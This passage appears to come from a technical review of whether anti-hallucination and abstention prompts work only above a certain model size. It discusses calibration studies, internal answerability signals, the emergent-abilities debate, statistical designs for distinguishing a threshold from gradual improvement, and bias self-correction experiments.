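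Always selecting the most probable reply can also produce sudden changes. Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a question, "I don't know" and one wrong answer. If the probability of "I don't know" rises from 45% at one model size to 55% at the next, the reply switches from the wrong answer to an abstention. Across thousands of questions, these switches would normally happen at different sizes, so the overall abstention rate would still rise gradually. Researchers have long disagreed about whether apparent jumps in ability come from the models or from the scoring method.

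### Does the error signal improve with size?

The classic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models formed a model ladder, meaning they shared the same data and training recipe. Most tests used the models straight after pretraining.

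The models answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, code and other subjects, then judged their own answers with P(True). In almost all cases, larger models judged their answers better. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this gap widened with model size. Larger models improved even though their own answers were harder to judge. Their wrong answers were more plausible, and smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge.

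These results favor a gradual improvement in the error signal, although four sizes could easily miss a break. They also show how the test itself can affect the trend:

- Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to help the models separate right answers from wrong ones.
- On code, one common measure of self-judgment did not improve with size. The smallest models' programs were almost always wrong, so these models could score well by giving every program a low probability.

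The signal may also reflect the question more than the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12B models, which had learned from different data, to predict whether they would know an answer. On trivia questions that only one of the two got right, the average predicted chance of knowing the answer was 46% to 48% for the model that was right and 41% for the one that was wrong. This difference of about six points suggests that the predictions depended largely on how hard a question was for any model. Such a signal can still help a model abstain, but it would miss gaps in knowledge specific to that model.

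The 52B model was well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true. But when the researchers replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely and its accuracy fell sharply. Even 20 worked examples didn't fix this. On the three-part account, the model had a good signal, but the signal did not control its reply.

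This is now mainly of historical interest, since post-training has changed how models respond to such options. The models that Ling and colleagues tested in 2025 had the opposite problem and chose "Unknown" too often.

### Signals that models carry but don't use

If a small model fails to abstain, researchers can look inside it to check whether the signal is missing or merely unused. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models questions paired with passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. One prompt only asked for an answer, while another also told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable.

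The researchers also trained a simple classifier on 800 examples to predict from each model's internal activity whether a question was answerable. The table compares the classifier with the models' replies on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a method catches most unanswerable questions and wrongly flags few answerable ones.

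| Model | Replies, no hint | Replies, hint | Internal activity, no hint | Internal activity, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 6 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 14 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 22 | 85 | 86 | 86 |

The hint greatly changed the replies but barely changed the internal signal. On the other two sets of questions, the signal was also strong without the hint, and the hint noticeably strengthened it in only one of six cases. Without the hint, the models had evidently detected that the answer was missing but answered anyway. The hint also lowered scores on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

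To check whether a model uses this signal, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from Flan-UL2. The model's F1 score on one set of questions fell from 50 to 31, which shows that the signal had influenced its replies even without a hint.

The three models come from different families, so the study can't show whether the signal grows with size, and the researchers left that question to future work. They cite earlier findings that models become easier to steer with prompts as they grow or as they receive more training on instructions. The ability to understand an instruction may therefore depend on post-training as much as on size. If a developer gave its large models more thorough post-training than its small ones, the difference could look like a size threshold.

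Newer and smaller models carry a similar signal. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) averaged the internal activity of Llama 3 8B over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones, then did the same for Gemma 3 12B. The difference is a "direction", and how far a new question's activity lies along it indicates whether the question is unanswerable. On questions from the collection used to compute the direction, F1 scores ranged from 76 to 96. The direction also performed better than a trained classifier on most unfamiliar collections.

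The direction also affected behavior. When Lavi and colleagues added enough of it to the models' activity, the models declined 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones. When the researchers subtracted it, the models declined 19% and 2%, respectively. Pushing a model towards abstention by changing its internal activity can thus make it stop distinguishing between the two kinds of question, as a heavy-handed prompt can.

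Because models with 8 to 12 billion parameters have this signal, its absence is unlikely to explain a size threshold above that range for prompts about supplied documents. Recalling a birthday is a different problem because the model has no passage to compare with the question and no list of the facts it failed to learn. The type of question also matters when there is no passage. After the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each set, the same directions reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on a mix of answerable questions and ones with no settled answer, but only 59 to 62 on questions with false premises.

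### When the wording is at fault

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence drives abstention when models answer from memory. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without the option to abstain, and the researchers estimated its confidence from the probability of its chosen answer. The models then saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option and a cautious prompt like the one in Kumaran's study of reported confidence.

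GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor the researchers tested. To test whether the link was causal, they altered Gemma's internal activity. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they shifted this activity towards the pattern for low confidence, and 7% when they shifted it towards the pattern for high confidence. Confidence therefore influences whether Gemma, a 27B model, answers a question.

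The published results also allow a rough calculation of E and J for the cautious prompt. J is approximate because the models changed some of their answers between rounds.

| Model | Declined | Wrong without the option | Wrong with it | E | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 45% | 31% | 14 points | 0.06 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 34% | 16% | 18 points | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 36% | 13% | 23 points | 0.10 |
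| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 32% | 4% | 28 points | 0.07 |

The prompt was twice as effective on DeepSeek as on Gemma when judged by E alone, and the E values for the three models of known size suggest that the effect grows steadily with model size. J shows no such trend. With the prompt, DeepSeek made fewer errors mainly because it declined far more questions, including about four fifths of those it had answered correctly without the prompt.

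The steady growth in E also depends on which models the table includes. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of questions. Its E was therefore probably no more than about 4 points, well below that of the much smaller Gemma. The order of sizes is debatable too, since DeepSeek uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which makes it smaller than Llama by that count.

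In the last part of the experiment, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, t, which the researchers raised from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o declined more questions as t rose, but the same prompt had no statistically significant effect on Gemma. From these results alone, someone could have concluded that following t requires a model with more than 27B parameters.

The paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Pro make that conclusion untenable. They kept the meaning and the answer format and changed little besides the wording. The most successful one replaced "if you are more than T% confident" with "should your confidence be above T%", and made similar substitutions elsewhere. With the confidence threshold at 100%, a model that follows the rule should decline nearly everything, and Gemma declined every question when given this version. The researchers chose it because of this result, so it shows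 what Gemma can do rather than how it responds to a typical prompt. But more than half of the paraphrases worked well, so the success did not depend on one wording. Gemma had the ability, but the original prompt was a poor match for the model.

However, better wording can't give a model a signal of which answers are wrong if it lacks one. A model can decline every question at t = 100% without knowing which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers used Gemma's internal activity to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, their method ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A separate test of Gemma's confidence in the same paper gave 81%, so it is unclear how weak the signal is. If smaller models have a much weaker signal for recalled facts, a prompt could still have a size threshold on questions about such facts, however carefully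 researchers word it.

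## What experiment would tell a threshold from a gradual improvement?

The experiment needs at least eight model sizes from one family and a score that gives credit for partial progress. Two sizes can't distinguish a size threshold from a gradual effect, because both can start at zero and end at the same score. Without partial credit, a jump may come from the scoring alone. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the sudden gains reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests.

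### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance typically stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. On simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

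Wei and colleagues also call a technique, such as a way of prompting, emergent if it fails to help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. On math word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models with at least 68 billion parameters.

A prompt can meet this definition even if its effect grows steadily with model size. Suppose its effect at five increasing sizes is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 points. The prompt helps only the two largest models, although its effect rises by the same amount at each step. A claim that a prompt "only works above" some size may therefore mean only that a steadily rising effect crosses zero there. Wei and colleagues list P(True) as emergent because it outperformed another measure of confidence only at 52 billion parameters. But Kadavath and colleagues, who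 ran that study, found that models' judgments of their own answers mostly improved gradually with size.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many jumps come from scoring. Let p be the chance that a model gets one token right, and suppose p rises smoothly with size. If an answer earns credit only when all L of its tokens are right, and the tokens are independent, the expected score is

p^L

For long answers, the value the formula gives stays near zero over much of the range and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens aren't, but it reproduces the general shape of published results.

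"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, using multiplication and addition with four GPT-3 models. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth rise. When the all-or-nothing score was kept but more test questions were added, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also created jumps on purpose, for example by giving image classifiers credit only if they labeled every handwritten digit in a set correctly.

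Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that genuine jumps are impossible. The GPT-3 models they tested had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show what happens within the 26-fold gap between the last two.

Changing how models are scored doesn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, the models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The trend in the probability the models gave to the correct option changed at the same loss.

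The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out jumps, improved before that point. But it was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability (lower is better). A smooth improvement in a score therefore doesn't prove that a model is learning the answers.

Du and colleagues' results look more like a change in slope than a sudden jump, and the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of question. Scores on TriviaQA, the test in their study most like the factual questions used to measure hallucination, improved smoothly from the start. Models with the same loss got similar scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one. A size threshold at 8 billion parameters might therefore hold for only one training recipe.

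Some tasks can only be solved by a model above a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't solve with too few layers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. Neither side can predict what effect a particular prompt will have, so researchers have to measure it.

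### How a constant gain becomes a jump

Suppose a prompt adds 5 percentage points to the share of claims that a model gets right, at every size. Each answer contains ten claims and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the scores are:

| Claims right, no prompt | Claims right, prompt | All ten right, no prompt | All ten right, prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
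| 50% | 55% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| 60% | 65% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| 70% | 75% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 85% | 10.7% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| 90% | 95% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

The prompt adds 5 points to the accuracy of single claims in every model, though the last column alone might suggest that it starts to work at the third or fourth size. The relative gain shrinks as models get larger, since the prompt multiplies the number of perfect answers by 2.6 in the smallest model and by 1.7 in the largest. The absolute gains rise less steeply if errors tend to occur in the same answers.

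*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but improves smoothly under a finer one. For a prompt, the answer depends on what the prompt is used for. The jump matters to a publisher who needs error-free biographies, because this prompt gains them almost nothing in a small model. But the jump isn't evidence that only large models understand the prompt.

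### Other causes of an apparent threshold

A small model may score so low that a test can't detect any improvement. With 100 ten-claim questions, the smallest model in the table has at least a 70% chance of scoring zero both with and without the prompt. The measured effect is then zero, even though the prompt more than doubles the model's chance of a perfect answer. The 3B model in the R-Tuning study had a similar problem on MMLU.

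The way a program or grader sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained can also create an apparent threshold. Suppose a prompt makes every model decline 20% of questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Large models write "I don't know", but small ones often write something vaguer that the grader marks as wrong. If the grader recognizes 5%, 10%, 30%, 80% and 95% of these refusals at five increasing model sizes, the measured effect is 1, 2, 6, 16 and 19 points. People should check a sample of replies by hand at every size.

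Mixing model families can also produce a false break. According to Wei and colleagues, arithmetic scores jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA. PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance. A chart that combines small LaMDA models with large PaLM models could therefore show a break caused by the change of family.

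*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly on its own. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for the two groups separately.

Even in a well-designed experiment, a single series of models of increasing size can show a jump by luck. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data, so the same recipe gives different models with different seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that solved problems longer than any seen in training and those that mostly failed. On the counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump in performance as size increased, while another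 produced an almost straight line.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar groups in a language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5 0.5B and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with a small share of MMLU questions. In one group of runs, the model scored near 0% on MMLU because it had failed to relearn the answer format. In the other, it scored 25% (chance) or more. The larger 1.5B model scored around chance or better in every run. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure, so the all-or-nothing accuracy score had not created them.

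Jumps can also occur during a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The ability to do simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly but at unpredictable points in training. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence, but some smaller models never did.

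An individual model can thus gain an ability suddenly even though the chance of gaining it rises gradually with size. These experiments used simple tasks and very small models, so they don't show that the effect of prompts against hallucination follows the same pattern. But a researcher with only one training run per size can't rule out that it does.

### The design

An experiment that guards against these false thresholds has eight parts:

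1. Use a model ladder with at least eight sizes.
2. Ask every model the same questions with and without the prompt.
3. Write several paraphrases of the prompt.
4. Include a placebo prompt, an irrelevant instruction of the same length.
5. Check that each model understands the instruction.
6. Score single claims, and measure the effect in log-odds as well as percentage points.
7. Fix the analysis plan before collecting results.
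8. Repeat the experiment on a second ladder.

The first requirement is strict because fitting a step means estimating three numbers: its lower level, its upper level and the position of the break. Four sizes leave only one measurement to test the fit, while eight leave five. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) had four model configurations and fitted only straight lines, because more flexible curves would have overfitted so few points.

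Testing only three model sizes reveals little about whether an improvement is sudden or gradual. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports "emergence-like jumps" in Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, partly because straight lines on logarithmic scales explained only 76% to 86% of the variation in most of its measures. With three points, however, a line must explain more than 99% of the variation before even the trend is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a poorer fit is almost no evidence for or against a jump.

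All the models also need the same post-training. If the budget allows, the researchers should train several models with different seeds at the sizes on either side of a suspected break.

Asking the same questions under both prompts greatly reduces the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the prompt changes the outcome on 10% of them, in either direction. Each question then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference, and the standard error of the average is about

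√(0.10/1,000) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

If each prompt had its own set of 1,000 questions and the models got about half of them wrong, the standard error of the difference in error rate between two prompts would be about 2.2 percentage points. Matching the precision of a paired design, where both prompts get the same questions, would take about five times as many questions.

The experiment needs paraphrases because Kumaran and colleagues found that rewording a failed prompt made Gemma respond to it. Every model should receive the same set. The average effect of the paraphrases shows how well a typical wording works, while the effect of the best one is closer to what the model can do. Researchers must choose the best paraphrase using different questions from those used to measure its effect. If ten paraphrases had no effect and each estimate had a standard error of 1 point, the best would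 appear to help by about 1.5 points on average, assuming independent errors.

The placebo tests whether the content of the prompt matters, because any extra sentence may change how long or formal a model's answers are. For the prompt "If you don't know the answer, say 'I don't know'", the placebo could be "These questions come from several sources and have no special order". If the placebo reduces wrong answers as much as the real prompt does, the instruction to abstain isn't responsible for the reduction.

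The instruction check should use questions that models can answer correctly without prior knowledge. For example, the prompt could list the capitals of five countries and tell the model to answer only from the list and otherwise say "I don't know". If models start passing this check at the same size that the prompt meant to reduce hallucination starts to work, the threshold is probably in following instructions, not in recognizing doubtful answers. Models that fail the check should stay in the main results, because removing them could hide a real threshold.

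The model size at which instruction training starts to help can change quickly. Wei and colleagues write that one form of this training harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

The choice of scale for the outcome also affects the shape of the curve. The log-odds of a probability p are

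log[p/(1 − p)]

On the log-odds scale, a change of one percentage point is larger near 0% or 100% than in the middle. If a prompt always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a right answer, it raises accuracy from 2% to 3.3% but from 50% to 62.2%. The same effect therefore looks almost absent in a weak model when measured in percentage points.

Log-odds are not always the better choice. In the ten-claim example, the constant gain of 5 points per claim is a log-odds gain of 0.20 in the smallest model and 0.75 in the largest. But an effect of zero is zero on both scales, so it is often most informative to measure the small models very precisely, to find out whether the effect is zero or just small. Using 4,000 questions instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error to about half a point.

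For prompts that ask for abstention, researchers should also report J and the probability of "I don't know", which can change smoothly even when the replies switch suddenly. Multiple-choice tests need particular care. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scores on such tests depend both on the probability a model gives to the right option and on how it spreads the rest among the wrong ones.

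The plan should name the main outcome, the curves to compare, the grading method and the number of questions. Otherwise, a researcher can keep trying combinations until one appears to show a threshold. With 20 prompts, three sets of questions and five scores, there are 300 curves, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about 15 thresholds even if none existed. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about BIG-Bench, where the tests, scores and model families form tens of thousands of combinations.

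The second ladder shows whether a break depends on one training recipe. The break need not occur at exactly the same number of parameters in both ladders, because a different amount or quality of training data could move it. Du and colleagues warn that pretraining losses aren't directly comparable between models trained on different text, so loss may not be a better guide than size.

### Two effects with the same end points

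Two invented series illustrate the comparison. Each number is the prompt effect in percentage points, and each model is twice the size of the one before.

| Series | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Both series begin at 0 and end at 10, so testing only the 0.5B and 64B models would give the same result for each. Testing only the 8B and 16B models would show a rise of 8 points in T and 2 in G, but not whether the rise in T was a break or part of a steep trend.

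One can fit a straight line against log size and the best-fitting step to the same data, then add up the squared distances between each curve and the data. The curve with the smaller total fits better.

| Series | Squared error, line | Squared error, best step |
|---|---|---|
| T | 36.0 | 1.9 |
| G | 0.6 | 21.9 |

The step function that best fits T has a lower level of 0.6 points, an upper level of 9.7 and a break somewhere between 8B and 16B. If the true relationship were a straight line, noise with a standard error of 1 point would produce a squared error of about 6. The straight line's squared error on T is far more than that, so it fits T poorly. A straight line fits G well, and a step fits it badly.

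The same figures would be much weaker evidence in a smaller study. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and noise around a true line would produce a squared error of about 60. The line's squared error of 36.0 for T could then be due to noise alone.

The most useful size to test next is about 11B, halfway between 8B and 16B on a logarithmic scale, because the curves disagree most clearly there. The line fitted to T predicts an effect of 5.7 points at that size, while the step predicts 0.6 if the break lies above it and 9.7 if the break lies below. Testing another model at 2B or 64B would be much less informative.

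### When the search itself finds a break

Choosing the position of a step after seeing the data unfairly favors a step over a gradual trend. With eight model sizes, the step could fall in any of seven positions. If the prompt has the same effect at every size, a test at one position fixed in advance wrongly finds a step 5% of the time. A researcher who tries all seven positions and reports the best one will wrongly find a step about 20% of the time.

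Standard significance tests don't allow for this search. They assume every quantity in the model has a true value even if the effect doesn't exist, but the position of a break has no true value if there is no break. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his earlier work on this problem to linear models with an unknown amount of noise.

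Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, showed how to use simulation to find the correct distribution for the test. He applied the method to growth in US national output and found that chance variation could explain the threshold an earlier study had reported.

For a prompt, a simple version of the simulation has four steps:

1. Fit the gradual model, such as a straight line, to the real results.
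2. Generate thousands of artificial series from that line, with as much random noise as the real measurements have.
3. Search each artificial series for its best step, exactly as in the real data, and calculate how much better the step fits than the line.
4. Count how often an artificial series favors the step as strongly as the real one does.

The share in step 4 is the corrected p-value. It allows for the search because every artificial series is searched the same way. In T, the step reduces the squared error by 34.1. If the straight line is true and the standard error is 1 point, fewer than 1 in 100,000 artificial series would show a reduction that large. If training runs differ by luck, as Zhao and colleagues found, the artificial series need that noise too, which weakens the evidence.

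The artificial series must come from a gradual effect, not a flat one, because a step fits any rising series better than a flat line does. Even G appears to have a break when compared with a flat line, since the best step cuts its squared error from 83.5 to 21.9. In models that combine a slope with a change of slope, *chngpt*, a statistical package for threshold models, avoids this mistake by keeping the ordinary slope in the no-threshold model, so it tests only for the break.

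Rejecting a straight line doesn't prove there is a true step, because a logistic curve can fit almost as well as a step. One such curve rises to 10 points and is halfway there at 11.3B. If its steepness s is 6, it goes from 10% to 90% of its height as the model roughly doubles in size, and its squared error for T is 2.0, compared with 1.9 for the step. If s is 4, the same rise takes a tripling in size and the squared error is 3.7, which is still too close to the step's to rule out the curve when the standard error is 1 point.

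The 11B model would help here too, because both of these logistic curves predict an effect of 5 points at that size. A result near 5 would therefore count against the step. A result near 9.7 would rule out both curves, but not a steeper one with its midpoint at 9.5B. With s at 12, most of that curve's rise happens while the model grows by only 44%. Testing more sizes can narrow the range in which the change happens, but no finite number of sizes can show that it is instantaneous.

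### Evidence for and against a threshold

These findings would support a size threshold:

- Several small models show an effect close to zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a useful gain.
- The effect becomes clear within about one doubling of size and remains clear in larger models.
- New models tested inside the gap fall near the lower or upper level.
- The break appears in single claims, in percentage points and in log-odds.
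- Most paraphrases produce a break at a similar size, and the placebo doesn't.
- The step's advantage is rare in data simulated from a plausible gradual curve.
- The break remains when the researchers train the models again with new seeds, and a second ladder also has one.

These findings would count against one:

- Small models show a small but real benefit that grows steadily with size.
- The effect rises in a straight line from harmful to helpful.
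- The jump disappears when each claim counts separately.
- A new wording or a better reading of the replies produces a clear effect in small models.
- The break coincides with a change of model family or post-training.
- Models tested inside the gap have intermediate effects.
- At a given size, some training runs respond to the prompt and others don't, and the share that respond rises gradually with size.

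## What have comparisons across model sizes found?

No published study appears to show that a prompt against hallucination works only above a certain model size. The clearest claim of a size threshold for any prompt is about social bias. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) concluded that an instruction to avoid stereotypes starts to work at 22 billion parameters. A year later, another group found a similar effect in a newer model with 3.8 billion parameters. Studies of abstention are smaller, and their results conflict. In one, a hint that some questions had no answer helped the smallest model most.

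### One long prompt, seven sizes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with each model three to five times as large as the one before. They trained each one on 400 billion tokens of the same mix of text. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

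The main test had about 200 pairs of responses, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters. The researchers used each model's probabilities to work out which response it favored. The prompt helped models favor the better response, and helped larger models more. This suggests a gradual effect, but choosing between two written responses is much easier than answering truthfully. The models scored highest in the honesty category, although they still made things up in conversation.

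TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse, was the closest test to hallucination. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained to reproduce the prompt's effect through context distillation. Distillation slightly improved the largest models, and larger models then seemed to be more accurate than smaller ones. A slight gain in the largest models fits both a threshold and a gradual effect. The two versions also saw the questions in different formats, which could account for a little of the difference. TruthfulQA examples worked much better as a prompt than the 14 conversations did, so a different prompt might have produced a different pattern across model sizes.

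On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse but improved the 13B and 52B models. The effect therefore changed from harmful to helpful somewhere between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, which is too wide a gap to tell whether the change was sudden. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt made models slightly worse, and the harm didn't noticeably depend on size.

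The toxicity results show that the shape of a curve can depend on the score used. When the models continued toxic sentences, the prompt reduced average toxicity more in larger models, and Askell and colleagues write that the larger reduction "emerges" at 12 billion parameters. Average toxicity changed smoothly with size. The toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations and the chance that at least one passed a cut-off changed less smoothly. The prompt lowered the worst-of-25 score in larger models but raised it in smaller ones. Unprompted toxicity also rose with size, so larger models had more toxicity to remove.

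Askell and colleagues also compared the prompt with two kinds of training:

- **Context distillation** did about as well as the prompt on many tests, though human raters preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time.
- **Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations** did less well, but adding two sample conversations to the input removed most of its disadvantage.

Fine-tuning on a prompt trains a model to predict text like the prompt, whereas context distillation trains it to respond as if it had just read the prompt. For example, a model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it quickly picks up the pattern once the counting begins.

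### The claim of a threshold at 22 billion

Ganguli and colleagues tested eight language models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same feedback data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

One of their three tests, BBQ, resembles a test of abstention. In a typical question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "Can't be determined". Adding "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to the prompt cut the 175B model's bias score by about 43%. Asking the model to reason first about how to avoid bias raised the reduction to 84%.

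The BBQ result is weak evidence for a size threshold because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to remove. Without the instruction, the bias score stayed near zero until 22 billion parameters and then rose abruptly to about 0.20.

When the text doesn't settle the question, a model that always picked one of the two people at random would get every answer wrong but still have a bias score of zero, because its errors would favor neither side. For hallucination, the relevant measure is how often the model chooses "Can't be determined" on these questions. That share rose with size both with and without the instruction. When the text did identify the person, accuracy was high throughout, but it was highest without the instruction and lowest with the instruction and the reasoning step.

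The second test, Winogender, provides better evidence. Models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." The researchers measured the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in each occupation's workforce. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so the instruction could have lowered it in any of the eight models. It did so only in the models with 22 billion parameters or more.

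Five models showed no reduction and three showed one, which is the pattern a size threshold predicts. But a correlation of 0.6 across 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.08, so the test could have missed a small effect in the smaller models. Using the same occupations with and without the instruction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With the reasoning step, the correlation came close to zero only at 175 billion parameters, so the effect kept growing with model size after it appeared instead of reaching full strength at once.

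The third test used questions about whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. Below 52 billion parameters, race made almost no difference with or without the instruction. At 52 billion, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students without the instruction and about 5 points more likely with it. So the same eight models showed an apparent break at 22 billion on one test and at 52 billion on another.

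The amount of training also mattered, even when model size stayed the same. With the instruction, the 175B model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of RLHF. It treated the two groups equally after about 600 steps, and was 10 points more likely to admit Black students after 1,000.

Ganguli and colleagues used one wording of the instruction for each test. They note that small changes in a prompt can have large effects and that they did not test for this systematically.

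### What does a threshold mean if training can move it?

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, repeated the Winogender test and part of BBQ on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. An instruction to avoid bias helped every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters. It made the 1-billion-parameter model worse, and the two smallest models couldn't give answers in the required format. The researchers conclude that the threshold is 3.8 billion parameters.

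That number depends on a single model. The two smallest models were versions of GPT-2, the 1B model was OLMo, the 3.8B model was Phi-3, and the three largest were Llama 2. The apparent break therefore coincides with a change of model family, and the study included no model between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3 also did better on BBQ than all three Llama 2 models, including the 70B version. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its safety training.

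They also tried three wordings of the Winogender instruction. The vaguest asked for an unbiased answer, the second mentioned gender stereotypes about occupations, and the third told the model to use "they". Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score with the third wording, but the smaller ones did not. Using "they" on request requires no understanding of bias, so the smaller models fell short at least partly because they had trouble following instructions.

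Mistral 7B, another model below 22 billion parameters, also responded strongly to an instruction. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave it BBQ questions whose text didn't contain enough information to answer them, and repeated an instruction to avoid bias over five rounds. Average accuracy across 11 kinds of bias rose from 83% to 95%, and accuracy on questions about age rose from 59% to 87%. Because "unknown" was always the right answer, the gain could reflect a general tendency to choose it more often.

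These later results are consistent with what Ganguli and colleagues found in their own models, but they show that 22 billion parameters is at most a minimum for one training recipe, not for models in general. The prompt may still work only above a minimum level of some ability, such as reliable instruction-following, that a model can reach through either size or training. To find that level, researchers would have to plot the prompt's effect against a direct measure of the ability as well as against parameter count.

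Comparing the same model at different stages of training separates these influences because its size stays fixed. Moon did this with four families of small models. In all four, scores under the stated confidence threshold improved from the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, to the second, which uses preferred and rejected answers. Moon notes that AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and co-authors, makes a similar comparison across the stages of Tulu 3 on unanswerable questions.

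### Recognizing questions without an answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested 20 models on SelfAware, a set of 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, such as whether we are alone in the universe. They gave the models each question by itself, with an instruction, or with an instruction and worked examples.

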